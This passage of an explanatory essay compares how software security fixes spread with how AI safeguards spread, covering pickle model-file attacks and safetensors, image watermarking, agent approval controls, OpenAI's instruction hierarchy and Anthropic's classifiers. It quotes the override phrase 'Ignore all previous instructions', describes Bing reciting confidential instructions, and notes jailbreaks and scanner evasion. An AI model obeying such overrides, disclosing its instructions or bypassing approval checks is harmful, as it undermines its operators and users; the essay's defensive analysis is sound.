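Before:  <%= h comment %>      encoded
         <%= comment %>        not encoded

After:   <%= comment %>        encoded
         <%= raw comment %>    not encoded
```

Before the change, a programmer who forgot one letter created a vulnerability. Afterwards, the protection applied unless a programmer deliberately typed `raw`. Django, a Python framework, had made the same change in 2008. React, which Facebook released in 2013, also encodes text automatically. The main way to bypass this is called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, a name that is hard to type by accident and easy for a reviewer to find.

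In a 2007 programming contest, nine professional teams had 30 hours to build the same web application, using different languages and frameworks. Finifter and Wagner later searched the applications for vulnerabilities. According to Naiakshina and colleagues, Finifter and Wagner found no relationship between programming language and security, but the protections that frameworks applied automatically worked well. Many of the frameworks also had optional tools for storing passwords safely, which the teams hardly ever used.

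Nine teams is a small sample. But the same programmers, working to the same deadline, benefited from the automatic protection and ignored the protection they had to opt into, which differences in skill between teams can't easily explain.

Automatic encoding also helps explain why cross-site scripting can be rare in well-built websites and still top MITRE's list. The defaults in Rails and React don't protect the WordPress plugins behind much of the growth in reports, because programmers write those plugins in PHP and usually have to encode output by hand.

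### Google's unsafe pages that fail to compile

The right protection depends on where in the page the text will go, so replacing angle brackets isn't always enough. Suppose a site lets visitors add a link to their profile, and an attacker enters an address that begins with `javascript:`. The address contains no angle brackets, so ordinary encoding may leave it unchanged. When someone clicks the link, the browser will run the rest of the address as a program.

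Google's engineers dealt with this as they had with SQL queries. Kern and colleagues created special types for content that is safe in a particular position, such as one for pieces of a web page and another for link addresses. Programmers can obtain these types only from a small set of approved functions, which encode the text or check it first. In simplified form:

```
page.insert("<p>" + comment + "</p>")         does not compile
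page.insert(paragraph(comment))               compiles
```

In the second line, `paragraph` encodes the comment and returns a value of the safe type. Google's page templates do something similar automatically, based on whether each value will appear in ordinary text, a link or a script. Security specialists therefore need to examine only a small amount of code carefully, instead of every page that Google produces.

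Wang, Bangert and Kern reported in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (2021) that cross-site scripting became less common in Google's code over two years as the company introduced these checks in browser code. Google was assessing its own method and had no comparison group. The result is more believable, though, because a compiler checks every line, including those written by a new programmer with no security training.

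Other companies may find this harder to copy. Google's tens of thousands of engineers share tools, and a central team can change them for everyone. A small company depends on what its framework offers. Browsers now have a similar check, called Trusted Types, which stops code from passing ordinary text to the most dangerous functions. But each site has to turn it on and adapt its code.

### Content Security Policy

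Content Security Policy (CSP) is an older browser protection that every site has to configure for itself. The site sends the browser a list of the scripts it may run. If an attacker puts a script tag into a comment, the browser should refuse to run the script because it isn't on the list.

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google examined how sites used Content Security Policy (CSP). They searched about 100 billion pages on more than a billion hostnames (such as www.example.com) and found policies on 1,680,867 hostnames. On 99.34% of those, the policy gave no benefit against cross-site scripting, which leaves about 11,000 where it gave any.

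The site owners had written a policy, so lack of interest doesn't explain the failures. Many sites had scripts written directly into their pages and kept them working by allowing all such scripts, including any an attacker inserted. Others allowed every script from a large outside domain. Of the 15 domains that sites most often allowed, 14 contained something an attacker could use to bypass the policy.

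These figures are ten years old, and sites may use CSP better now. The comparison with automatic encoding is slightly unfair, because writing a good policy for an existing site is much harder than encoding a comment. But that difficulty is part of the explanation, since every site owner had to solve a problem that a few specialists could have solved once.

The researchers recommended that a site generate a new random number for each page, attach it to its own scripts and tell the browser to run only scripts with that number. An attacker can't predict the number. A framework can do all of this by default, so that site owners don't have to get the setting right themselves.

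### Where a default cannot reach

The evidence for changing defaults is stronger, partly because few studies have tested teaching directly. None of these researchers trained one group of programmers, left another untrained and counted the vulnerabilities in each group's work a year later. The password experiments measured what programmers already knew and how they responded when asked for security. A good course might do more than a textbook that never mentions the attack.

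Warning developers at the right moment is a promising way to teach them. In an experiment by Gorski and colleagues with 53 GitHub users, a programming tool gave some of them security advice when their code was unsafe. Naiakshina and colleagues report that 73% of those who received the advice improved their code. Warnings under a Stack Overflow post did much less, perhaps because readers could copy the code without looking at them. Still, 27% of those who received the tool's advice left their code as it was, which they couldn't have done if the code had failed to compile.

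In *Security Mindset*, a veteran security practitioner recalls spending years looking for ways to make whole classes of vulnerability impossible for a developer to introduce, and finding them for "only roughly 80%" of web application vulnerabilities. This figure is one person's recollection, without a list of the classes or a count of the bugs, so the true number could easily be 60% or 90%. It is also an estimate of what a determined designer could prevent, which is much more than companies have prevented in practice.

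Password storage is one problem that remains. Naiakshina and colleagues looked for a framework that would protect passwords unless the programmer turned the protection off, and found none. They think this is because a framework can't easily stop a programmer from saving text, and a database can't distinguish a password from other text. Permissions are even harder to protect by default. A customer may be able to see someone else's invoice by changing the invoice number in a web address, even if the query is perfectly parameterised, because the tool can't restrict who sees which invoice unless a programmer specifies the rules.

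AI agents create another gap. An ordinary website needs only a few kinds of query, so its programmer can set their structure in advance. A company that connects an AI model to its database may want the model to write new queries for questions nobody anticipated. Datadog points out that this conflicts with the usual rule against running SQL supplied by a user. Prepared statements would have stopped the attack on the PostgreSQL sample, but they don't prevent a single well-formed query from reading data the user shouldn't see. To prevent that, the company has to limit what the model's database account can read.

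Defaults can also become outdated. Spring's password helper repeated its hashing step 1,024 times, which met the researchers' standard in 2017, although other researchers commonly assumed four times as many. As computers get faster, somebody has to raise that number. When the framework's maintainers do, every new project that uses the helper benefits, but programmers who learned an old method in a course may keep using it for years. Ten of the freelancers and one of the students used MD5, an old hash function that is far too fast for passwords.

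Someone also has to understand a class of vulnerability well enough to design the default. The client in *Security Mindset* that wrote a new filter every year was repeating a mistake the whole industry had made with cross-site scripting. According to the essay, many remedies failed before people understood what a correct fix looked like. The essayist also found it hard to get most programmers to think like attackers, but saw much better results when a team had one or two members who did. Training one or two people per team is easier than training every programmer, and the benefits spread further if those people write the tools that everyone else uses.

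## The view that AI safeguards will lag in the same way

AI developers face many of the pressures that slowed the fixes for SQL injection and memory errors. They compete to release products first, and their customers can't easily see how safe a product is. The simplest forecast is therefore that AI safeguards will spread just as slowly.

*Security Mindset*, published in 2022 under the name elspood, makes a very pessimistic version of this case. It is mainly concerned with alignment, the problem of making a highly capable AI system pursue the aims its makers intended. Security engineers have decades of experience and know dozens of kinds of bug, but they still cannot produce secure software. Elspood guesses that only a few programs of any complexity could go a year without someone claiming a million-dollar reward for breaking them, and estimates that alignment is harder than software security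 by "several magnitudes of difficulty". The essay concludes that people should expect catastrophe from an advanced AI system unless someone deliberately prevents it.

Elspood gives several reasons why alignment is harder. The software industry understood cross-site scripting only after many fixes had failed, but alignment researchers may not get to learn that way, because the first serious failure could be fatal. Some of the best software fixes also restricted programmers. Buffer overflows vanished from web applications once programmers could no longer manage memory directly, but AI researchers are unlikely to accept comparable limits on their work. And a company that neglects alignment will not see its share price fall as a warning. Elspood mostly proposes changes to incentives, including cash rewards for people who reveal risky AI projects.

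This argument is more about how hard it is to find a fix than how fast the fix then spreads. It also treats software security as a single problem. Software as a whole is still insecure, but Google has almost eliminated memory errors from Android's Rust code, and elspood found ways to prevent roughly 80% of web application vulnerabilities. The essay gives much stronger reasons to doubt that anyone will soon make AI safe in general than to doubt that a particular safeguard could reach most users within a few years.

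In December 2025, David C warned that companies are on a path to build generative AI into most applications, much as they once built databases into websites. He fears "a similar wave of breaches" if they don't design for prompt injection. He adds that even experienced web developers often don't understand this attack, and that some courses on building AI systems leave it out.

SQL injection peaked around 2010, about twelve years after the *Phrack* article of 1998. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, so on the same timeline prompt injection would peak around 2034. David C does not make this prediction, and the peak could come much sooner if companies adopt AI faster than they adopted databases.

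AI safeguards whose adoption researchers have counted provide a better test. Most of these depend on many separate people, unlike the filters that a provider can change on its own servers.

### Why opening a model file can run a program

A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers. To share it, a developer saves it to a file, often in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and Python runs those instructions when somebody loads the file.

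Most of these instructions do harmless things, such as creating a list or storing a value. But some objects need more preparation. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to read its numbers from a second file. Pickle therefore has one instruction that fetches a Python function by name and another that runs it on values from the pickle file. Whoever writes the pickle file can name almost any function, including `os.system`, which runs a command on the computer.

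Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, demonstrated the attack on a small model that recognises handwritten numbers. In simplified form:

```
Original file                  Tampered file

                               fetch os.system
                               run it on a command
fetch the SimpleNN class       fetch the SimpleNN class
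build an empty model           build an empty model
fill in the numbers            fill in the numbers
```

Their command only listed the files in the current folder, but an attacker could just as easily delete them. The original instructions are still there, so the model can load as usual and the victim may notice nothing.

Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. They have also found real attacks on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, including pickle files that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the computer.

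In September 2022 Hugging Face, the company behind the site of the same name, released a file format named safetensors. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) describes its layout. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, the header lists the name and type of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for fetching or running a function, so the file contains nothing for Python to execute. Safetensors works much like a parameterised query, because the program's code determines in advance what will happen and the stranger supplies only data.

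A safetensors file can't hold the model's architecture (the plan for how its numbers combine) or any custom code, so the program that opens the file has to supply them. Within that limit, safetensors is a complete fix for this kind of attack, so its spread can fairly be compared with that of older complete fixes.

### How far the safe format has spread

Kellas and colleagues checked the formats of popular models on Hugging Face ten times between January 2023 and March 2025. They counted repositories (the folders where developers publish models) that had at least 1,000 downloads a month. The first count included 2,296 repositories and the last 16,661.

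In March 2025, two and a half years after the release of safetensors, 44.9% of the popular repositories still contained a pickle file, and 21% offered their models only as pickle. The 21% may be too low, because the paper also mentions 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of the final total. People downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month.

The pickle-only share is the better measure of the danger, because a repository with both formats can be safe to use if the program loads the safetensors file. Repositories with both had 1.7 billion downloads a month, but the download counts don't show which file each program opened. Downloads of pickle models were still rising, probably in part because Hugging Face was growing quickly.

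Old pickle files were still common in March 2025, even though developers replace AI models often and the files might have been expected to disappear without anyone converting them. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were still pickle-only. More than 500 pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel, whose engineers almost certainly knew the risk.

Casey, Damian and colleagues studied 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that dated from before safetensors and that someone had changed in 2024. Their figures imply that about 400 of these, or 39%, had gained a safetensors file by the end of August 2024. This probably overstates the share for old models in general, because adding the file was itself a change and could bring an otherwise neglected repository into the sample.

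Nearly all of these additions came from an automatic converter. PyTorch, the main software for building AI models, normally saves them in a format based on pickle. Hugging Face's converter copies the numbers from such a file into a safetensors file and sends the model's owner a request to add it, which the owner only has to accept. Anyone can ask for any public model to be converted.

The converter sent requests to 35,094 repositories. Owners accepted 13.9% of the requests and left 83.5% open. They accepted 93% of the requests that Hugging Face's own staff made.

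These figures don't necessarily show indifference, because an open request isn't a refusal. The request may have come from a stranger, and the owner may have abandoned the model or never seen the message. The acceptance rate also rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

Some owners had good reasons to hesitate. Casey and colleagues found 27 requests that developers had discussed, and a common concern was whether the converted file worked properly. Some converted files crashed, and some models performed worse. When one developer questioned the point of the new format, another answered that faster loading was a bigger attraction than the protection. In February 2024 the security firm HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could hijack the conversion service itself. The service opened the old pickle files with PyTorch's ordinary loader, which exposed it to the kind of attack the new format was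 meant to prevent.

Converting to safetensors rarely removed the old risk completely, because 98.7% of the repositories that added a safetensors file also kept the old file. Google similarly exempted older Android apps from its new restriction so that they would keep working.

### A safe loader that some libraries switch off

PyTorch's developers tried to make the old files safer to open. In 2022 they added a loader that reads pickle files but runs only functions on a short approved list. At first programmers had to ask for it. About two years later, version 2.6 made it the default. (Kellas and colleagues date that version to November 2024.)

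A default like this can protect people who have never heard of pickle attacks, as automatic encoding did for cross-site scripting, but only if their files still open. Kellas and colleagues were able to examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that the safe loader blocks. People had downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in the last month of the study. Many of the blocked functions came from widely used libraries.

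One example is Flair, a library for analysing text. Its model for finding names in English text has had more than a million downloads and uses functions outside PyTorch's list. Flair's developers kept it working by turning off the safe loader in their own code, so anyone who loads a model through Flair loses the protection without having chosen to. A Flair user could rely on Hugging Face's scanner, but it marks this model as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's operations and the library's source code to establish that it was harmless. Few users would do that, and people who see warnings about harmless files probably learn to ignore warnings.

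Scanners also miss real attacks, because they look for functions that someone has already listed as dangerous. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. The filters that the client in *Security Mindset* kept writing against cross-site scripting had the same weakness.

The researchers built a tool, PickleBall, that reads a library's source code to find out which functions its models need and blocks everything else. In their tests it stopped all 84 malicious models and added about 2.6% to loading time. It also loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, more than PyTorch's loader did, but one in five still failed to load. The developers of a library whose models failed would have the same reason to switch the protection off as Flair's developers.

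Compatibility therefore explains much of the remaining pickle problem. Incentives also explain some of it, because the person who converts a model gets faster loading, but the protection mostly benefits strangers who download it.

### Marks on AI-generated images

Marking AI-generated images is a weaker safeguard than a safe file format, because people can often remove the marks. Each image service also has to add the marks itself. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators. They asked each one for a picture of a PhD student and a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, or of a flood in Maastricht if the service refused the Trump request. They then searched the images for hidden watermarks and for labels in the metadata, the descriptive text stored with each picture.

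They found machine-readable marks in images from 19 of the 50 generators (38%). Five of those marked only some of their images, so 14 marked every image the team checked. Nine generators put a visible label on the fake photograph, but five of these let users remove it, in some cases by paying. Only four (8%) always labelled the image.

| Kind of generator | Marked at least some images | Always showed a visible label |
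|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own model | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Apps using another company's model and naming it | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Models and demonstrations on Hugging Face | 2 of 10 | None of 10 |
| Apps using another company's model under their own brand | 3 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The marks were rarer when a model was used outside its maker's own product. OpenAI and Stability AI mark images in their own services, but apps that use their models over the internet don't automatically get the marks. A provider's other customers may therefore not have a safeguard that the provider's own app has.

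Rijsbosch and colleagues also describe conflicting incentives for marking AI-generated images. Many customers want pictures without any sign of AI, and a service that removes the label for paying users makes money by leaving out the safeguard. Large companies have reasons to mark images, because some run social networks and may face liability for what spreads there, and because training new models on AI-generated images can make those models worse.

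The results may understate how many generators mark their images, since the researchers could test for hidden watermarks only where a public detector existed. They may also overstate how well marking works in practice, because the most common mark was metadata, used by 12 generators, and social networks often strip metadata from images automatically.

### The European marking duty

The team ran its test before marking was compulsory in the European Union, so the low figures did not reflect violations of the law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amending law gave systems already on the market until 2 December, which has now passed, according to *You talkin to me*, a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Providers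 don't have to mark content that was already in circulation before August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so an app maker with sales of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. The marks must be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible.

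A separate rule, which took effect in August without an extension, requires anyone who deploys a system to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. It addresses the area with the weakest result in the 50-generator test.

The companies with the most to lose have responded. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, and MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI among them. Signing is voluntary, as it was with the American software pledge, but a signatory can use the code's measures to show that it complies with the law. A company that doesn't sign has to convince regulators that its own method is adequate. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic explained how it would mark text from its Claude models.

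Enforcement will be harder among smaller apps. In the 50-generator study, only three of the 40 systems outside Hugging Face had a provider based in the EU. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), common technical standards for the marks are still being drafted, and the EU's first complete national enforcement body for the act is an office in Poland that opened in October.

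If Rijsbosch and colleagues repeated their test in 2027 and found a sharp rise in the share of commercial apps that mark their images, that would suggest incentives had been the main obstacle, since the technology already existed in 2025. A rise limited to the biggest companies would suggest that the law had mainly affected companies that already marked their images.

### Approval prompts in AI agents

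An AI agent is a system in which a model takes actions, such as editing files or visiting websites, with limited supervision. A mistaken or hijacked agent can do damage directly, so its developers need to control what it can do. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) looked for such controls in the code, settings, documentation and tests of 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub.

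In 148 of the projects, the model could choose commands to run on the user's computer. Here is how many of those 148 had each kind of control:

| Control | Projects |
|---|---|
| Approval or authorisation before a sensitive action | 137 (92.6%) |
| A sandbox or other isolation | 103 (69.6%) |
| Rules about which actions are allowed | 98 (66.2%) |

Safeguards of some kind are therefore common in popular projects, but an agent can often do the same thing by several routes. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, can act through typed commands, files, a browser and plugins. If an agent asks for permission before it deletes a file with a typed command, but a plugin can delete the same file without asking, the approval step gives little protection. Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes of this kind in 152 of the 157 projects. They didn't test whether an attacker could exploit the overlaps, and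 they treat them as places to check rather than confirmed vulnerabilities.

Programmers had the same difficulty with SQL injection, where one careless query could leave a program vulnerable even if all the others were safe. Google solved it by forcing every query through a wrapper that accepted only safe text. An agent developer could try something similar by sending every sensitive action through one permission check, but that is harder when users can add plugins that the developer has never seen.

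Tests for prompt injection or similar deliberate attacks were much less common than the controls. Only eight projects (5.1%) had them, although 137 had ordinary software tests and 95 had security or safety tests of some kind. One of the eight projects tests whether a helper agent receives its fixed instructions before any text from files or the user. Developers may run other tests privately, but without attack tests they could break a working defence in the next update and not notice.

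The study records whether a control exists, not whether it works or whether users leave it on. Some agents also have automatic modes that may let actions go ahead without the approval they normally need. The 92.6% is therefore best read as the share of projects that include the safeguard, and the share of users it protects could be much lower.

### What agent companies disclose

Commercial agents are harder to inspect because most of their code is secret. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used public information to record 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They asked the companies for corrections but received substantive comments on only four agents.

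For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no published results from the company's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. The developers of nine agents reported scores on tests of ability, so at least some companies were willing to publish results when they helped sell the product. Buyers of these agents are in much the same position as the buyers in Akerlof's car market, who couldn't tell good cars from bad.

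But a company can test its product without telling anyone. Staufer and colleagues label "none found" separately from a confirmed absence. For example, an outside firm had tried to break into HubSpot's Breeze agents, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but no safety results for Comet, its browser agent. The 25 out of 30 is therefore not the share of agents that nobody had tested.

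The researchers found documented sandboxing or similar isolation for nine agents and a documented way to stop or pause 20, though more agents may have these safeguards without public documentation. They found no documented stop option for four agents, even though those agents could act on their own.

In the AI Agent Index, companies that sell ready-made agents to consumers tend to build in protections, while those that sell tools for making agents often provide safeguards as optional modules that customers must set up. The AI Agent Index found guardrail options but no sandboxing for seven of the 13 business platforms. These customers are in the same position as site owners who each had to write their own Content Security Policy, and very few of those policies worked. According to the index's website, no single company bears clear responsibility when one firm supplies the model, another builds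 the agent and a third deploys it.

### Signs of a shorter delay

The best evidence against an equally long delay is how soon approval controls became common in projects that let a model run commands. Dai and colleagues found them in more than nine-tenths of such projects, four years or less after the term "prompt injection" was coined. By contrast, about twelve years after SQL injection became public, few of the websites that depended on databases had protected themselves, according to David C.

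These were popular projects, though, and popular PHP projects also had fewer copied flaws than the rest. An approval prompt is easier to add than a complete fix, and it is useful every day because it stops an agent's accidental mistakes as well as attacks. Users can also see it. Sandboxes, which users are less likely to notice, were less common, and attack tests, which users never see, were rare. American software companies showed a similar preference when they reported on new login protections far more often than on removing whole classes of vulnerability.

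Model files allow a more direct comparison. Thirty months after Google released its fix for the Android web-page flaw, 70.6% of devices had it. At the same point after the release of safetensors, about 55% of popular Hugging Face repositories contained no pickle file, and up to 79% offered a format other than pickle. The measures differ because one counts devices and the other counts repositories, and some of these models may never have existed as pickle files. But safetensors seems to have spread about as fast as the Android fix, and much faster than parameterised queries or memory-safe languages.

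PyTorch's developers also moved quickly, making their safe loader the default about two years after introducing it. By contrast, Go's standard database function still accepts queries made by joining text, more than two decades after MySQL introduced prepared statements. Lawmakers have also acted sooner on AI. The EU's marking duty took effect two years after the AI Act was adopted, but the EU's main duties to prevent flaws such as SQL injection will not bind software makers until December 2027.

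Fast early adoption doesn't guarantee that the rest will follow quickly. On the Android curve, a new version reached half of all devices in less than a year but took more than three years to reach 95%. The remaining pickle files may take even longer, because they include models that the safe loader rejects and models whose owners no longer answer messages.

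## The view that a few AI companies can protect everyone quickly

Replacing the remaining pickle files depends on thousands of model owners. But a provider that runs a model on its own servers can change the model or put a new filter around it, and everyone who uses that model gets the change without rewriting any code. People who expect AI safeguards to spread quickly point out that most use of capable models goes through a few such providers.

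OpenAI's release of GPT‑4o mini shows how fast a provider can act. According to the launch announcement, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), ChatGPT users with free, Plus and Team accounts got the small model in place of GPT-3.5 on 18 July 2024, and Enterprise customers were to get it the following week. By contrast, the Android web-page fix took years to spread because manufacturers, network operators and phone owners all had to act.

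The case for expecting AI safeguards to spread quickly depends mainly on how few AI providers there are. Websites also run on central servers, and an owner who corrects a faulty database query protects every visitor at once. SQL injection persisted because millions of owners and programmers each had to correct their own queries. Comparing AI with phones, which have to be updated one by one, therefore exaggerates the advantage of central servers.

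### Ranking instructions by who gave them

A language model processes the developer's instructions and the user's text together, so a user can try telling it to disregard the developer. Williams-King and colleagues write that this attack on OpenAI's leading models began in September 2022 and that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" worked for 22 months. Microsoft's Bing assistant had the same weakness. When a user told it to ignore its instructions and asked what was written in the document above, it replied that the instructions were confidential and then began to recite them.

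OpenAI responded by training models to rank instructions by their source, a method called the instruction hierarchy. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI introduced it in April 2024. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then any text from outside tools, such as a web page. When two conflict, the model should follow the more trusted one. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it not to give away answers. If a student asks for just the solution, the model should suggest a first step instead.

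OpenAI teaches this by training the model on conversations with conflicting instructions and rewarding it for following the right one. In its newer training tasks, a trusted message might restrict the model to answering yes or no, while a less trusted message prompts it to say something else. A short program can check the reply, so OpenAI doesn't have to rely on another AI model to judge it.

GPT-4o mini was the first model to use the method. The research was finished about 19 months after the first attacks, and deployment took three more months. But the launch announcement mentions the safeguard only for the version in the API, the interface through which other companies' programs use the model. Those companies had to choose the new model themselves. They had good reason to, because it was more than 60% cheaper than GPT-3.5 Turbo and did better on tests. A developer could get the safeguard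 without caring about it, much as some people adopted safetensors because it loads faster.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its newer training tasks raised a small model's score on conflicts between developers and users from 0.83 to 0.95. The model was internal, so the result doesn't show that customers got the improvement. The model's win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%. A provider that can change a model for everyone in a day may still hesitate if the change makes the product less popular. But OpenAI published the training tasks, so other companies can use them without repeating the work.

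### Anthropic's filters for weapons questions

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are AI models that check what people ask Claude and what it answers, and block material that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company makes them. The company first writes a list of rules about what is allowed, which permit a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many example requests and answers, including translations and imitations of known attacks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples. If attackers find a new trick, the company can generate examples of it and train new classifiers.

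Anthropic invited outsiders to test a prototype by looking for a universal jailbreak, in this case a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic announced a version of its classifiers that needed less computation, though it still added 23.7% to the computation used to answer requests. In a public trial that week, one team found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic first deployed the classifiers in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing the stricter protections before any of its models required them, which probably helped it deploy them so soon.

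*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper Anthropic's researchers published in January 2026, acknowledges that the extra computation and unnecessary refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system. The researchers had found that the classifiers worked better if they read each answer together with the request, but this required 50% more computation. So they added a first check that needs very little computation and reuses calculations Claude makes anyway while writing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the more intensive check. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system adds about 1% to the computation required, and in a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

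For a hypothetical provider that spends $1 billion a year answering requests, the first version would cost $237 million a year and the newer one about $10 million. A company that can install a safeguard for everyone also has to pay to run it for everyone, so a saving like this can determine whether it uses the safeguard widely.

### Slow to invent and quick to deploy

| Safeguard | Time to develop | Time from announcement to first deployment |
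|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | 19 months after the first attacks | 3 months |
| First constitutional classifiers | Hard to date, since researchers described similar attacks more than ten years earlier | A little over 3 months |
| Cheaper classifiers | 11 months after the first version | Already in use |

With software bugs, most of the delay came after a fix existed. Hoare's customers had automatic bounds checks in 1963, but other people did not use them. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, put their methods into products within months of getting them to work. If that is typical, research speed will matter more than adoption speed for safeguards that providers control.

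Three cases from two companies are too few to show that quick deployment is typical. Each company was deploying its own invention, and a method that a company published and then abandoned would not appear in the table. Companies choose when to publish and may wait until a product is nearly ready. The first deployment is only the start of the adoption lag, and the companies did not announce what share of their traffic each safeguard covered.

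### From one provider to the others

A safeguard at one company doesn't protect another company's customers. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top". He says that other companies can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them, and that competition for staff gives them a reason to. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

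He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the argument, but safeguards against biological weapons did spread among the leading companies. The *Second Key Update* to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened the protections on new models within a few months. None of the companies had been able to rule out through testing that its model could help someone create such a weapon. They reported tighter security, controls on use and real-time monitoring.

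Bengio and colleagues also counted at least 12 companies with frontier AI safety frameworks in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year. In these documents, a company describes how it will test its most capable models for serious dangers and what it will do if it finds them. The three companies with stronger protections are better evidence of adoption, because a framework may only describe safeguards the company intends to build.

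Three companies acted within months, which is fast by the standards of software security. Their similar models also reached a similar level of danger at about the same time, so the companies may have acted for the same reason without copying one another.

### Models that the safeguard leaves out

Even a provider with full control may protect only some of its models. When Claude Opus 4 got the stricter protections, Claude Sonnet 4 stayed on the lower level, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that all the company's earlier models had that lower level, which included training to refuse dangerous weapons requests. Anthropic also gives some users access to models whose answers the classifiers don't restrict.

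These gaps were deliberate. Anthropic wanted the extra protection for models that might give real help with a weapon, and a weaker model may not need it. But the protection did not cover all of Anthropic's customers from May 2025.

Products can also stay on an old model for a long time. A company that has built a customer-service system around one model may not want to switch, because the new model may word its answers differently and the company would have to retest everything. Safeguards that providers add through training reach that company only when it switches, but providers can put a filter around an old model as well as a new one. They can also shut the old model down, which Google could not do to old phones. That would force customers to switch, but some would have to change their products to do so.

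How much these gaps matter depends on whom the safeguard is meant to protect. A recruiter who receives a CV with a hidden instruction benefits as soon as her own AI system resists it, whatever other companies do. If 95% of such systems have a good defence, most recruiters are safer. But someone who wants help with a weapon can look for a model that doesn't filter such requests. Covering 95% of use might prevent much less than 95% of the harm, because the people the filter is meant to stop would move to the other 5%.

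### Copies that no provider can change

Attackers blocked by a provider's safeguards can switch to open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that these models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and that the gap had shrunk. If a provider adds a filter because its new model could help someone make a weapon, an open-weight model with similar abilities may be available within about a year, and anyone could run it without the filter. The filter would still have delayed some attackers, and governments could use that time to prepare.

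People already misuse open-weight models in this way. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The original developers can't update the modified copies, and Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards for open-weight models as immature.

A promising approach is to remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this resists tampering better than trying to suppress the knowledge later. Every copy of the model then has the protection from the start, and nobody has to keep it up to date. But this doesn't help with models that developers released without it. It is also hard to find every dangerous document in a huge training set, and some knowledge, such as programming, is useful to both software companies and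 criminals.

If someone stole a closed model, there would be another uncontrolled copy. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls with Claude Opus 4 to make theft harder, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. The model's files are very large, so the limits give staff time to notice. If the files took up a terabyte and only ten gigabytes could leave each day (both invented figures), stealing them would take 100 days. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them.

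### What the companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, which makes AI models for businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

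These scores measure what companies wrote, not whether they kept their promises. A company may have excellent safeguards despite a vague document, or may ignore a detailed one. The researchers also accept that low scores may be natural, since they were comparing a young field with industries that have managed serious risks for decades.

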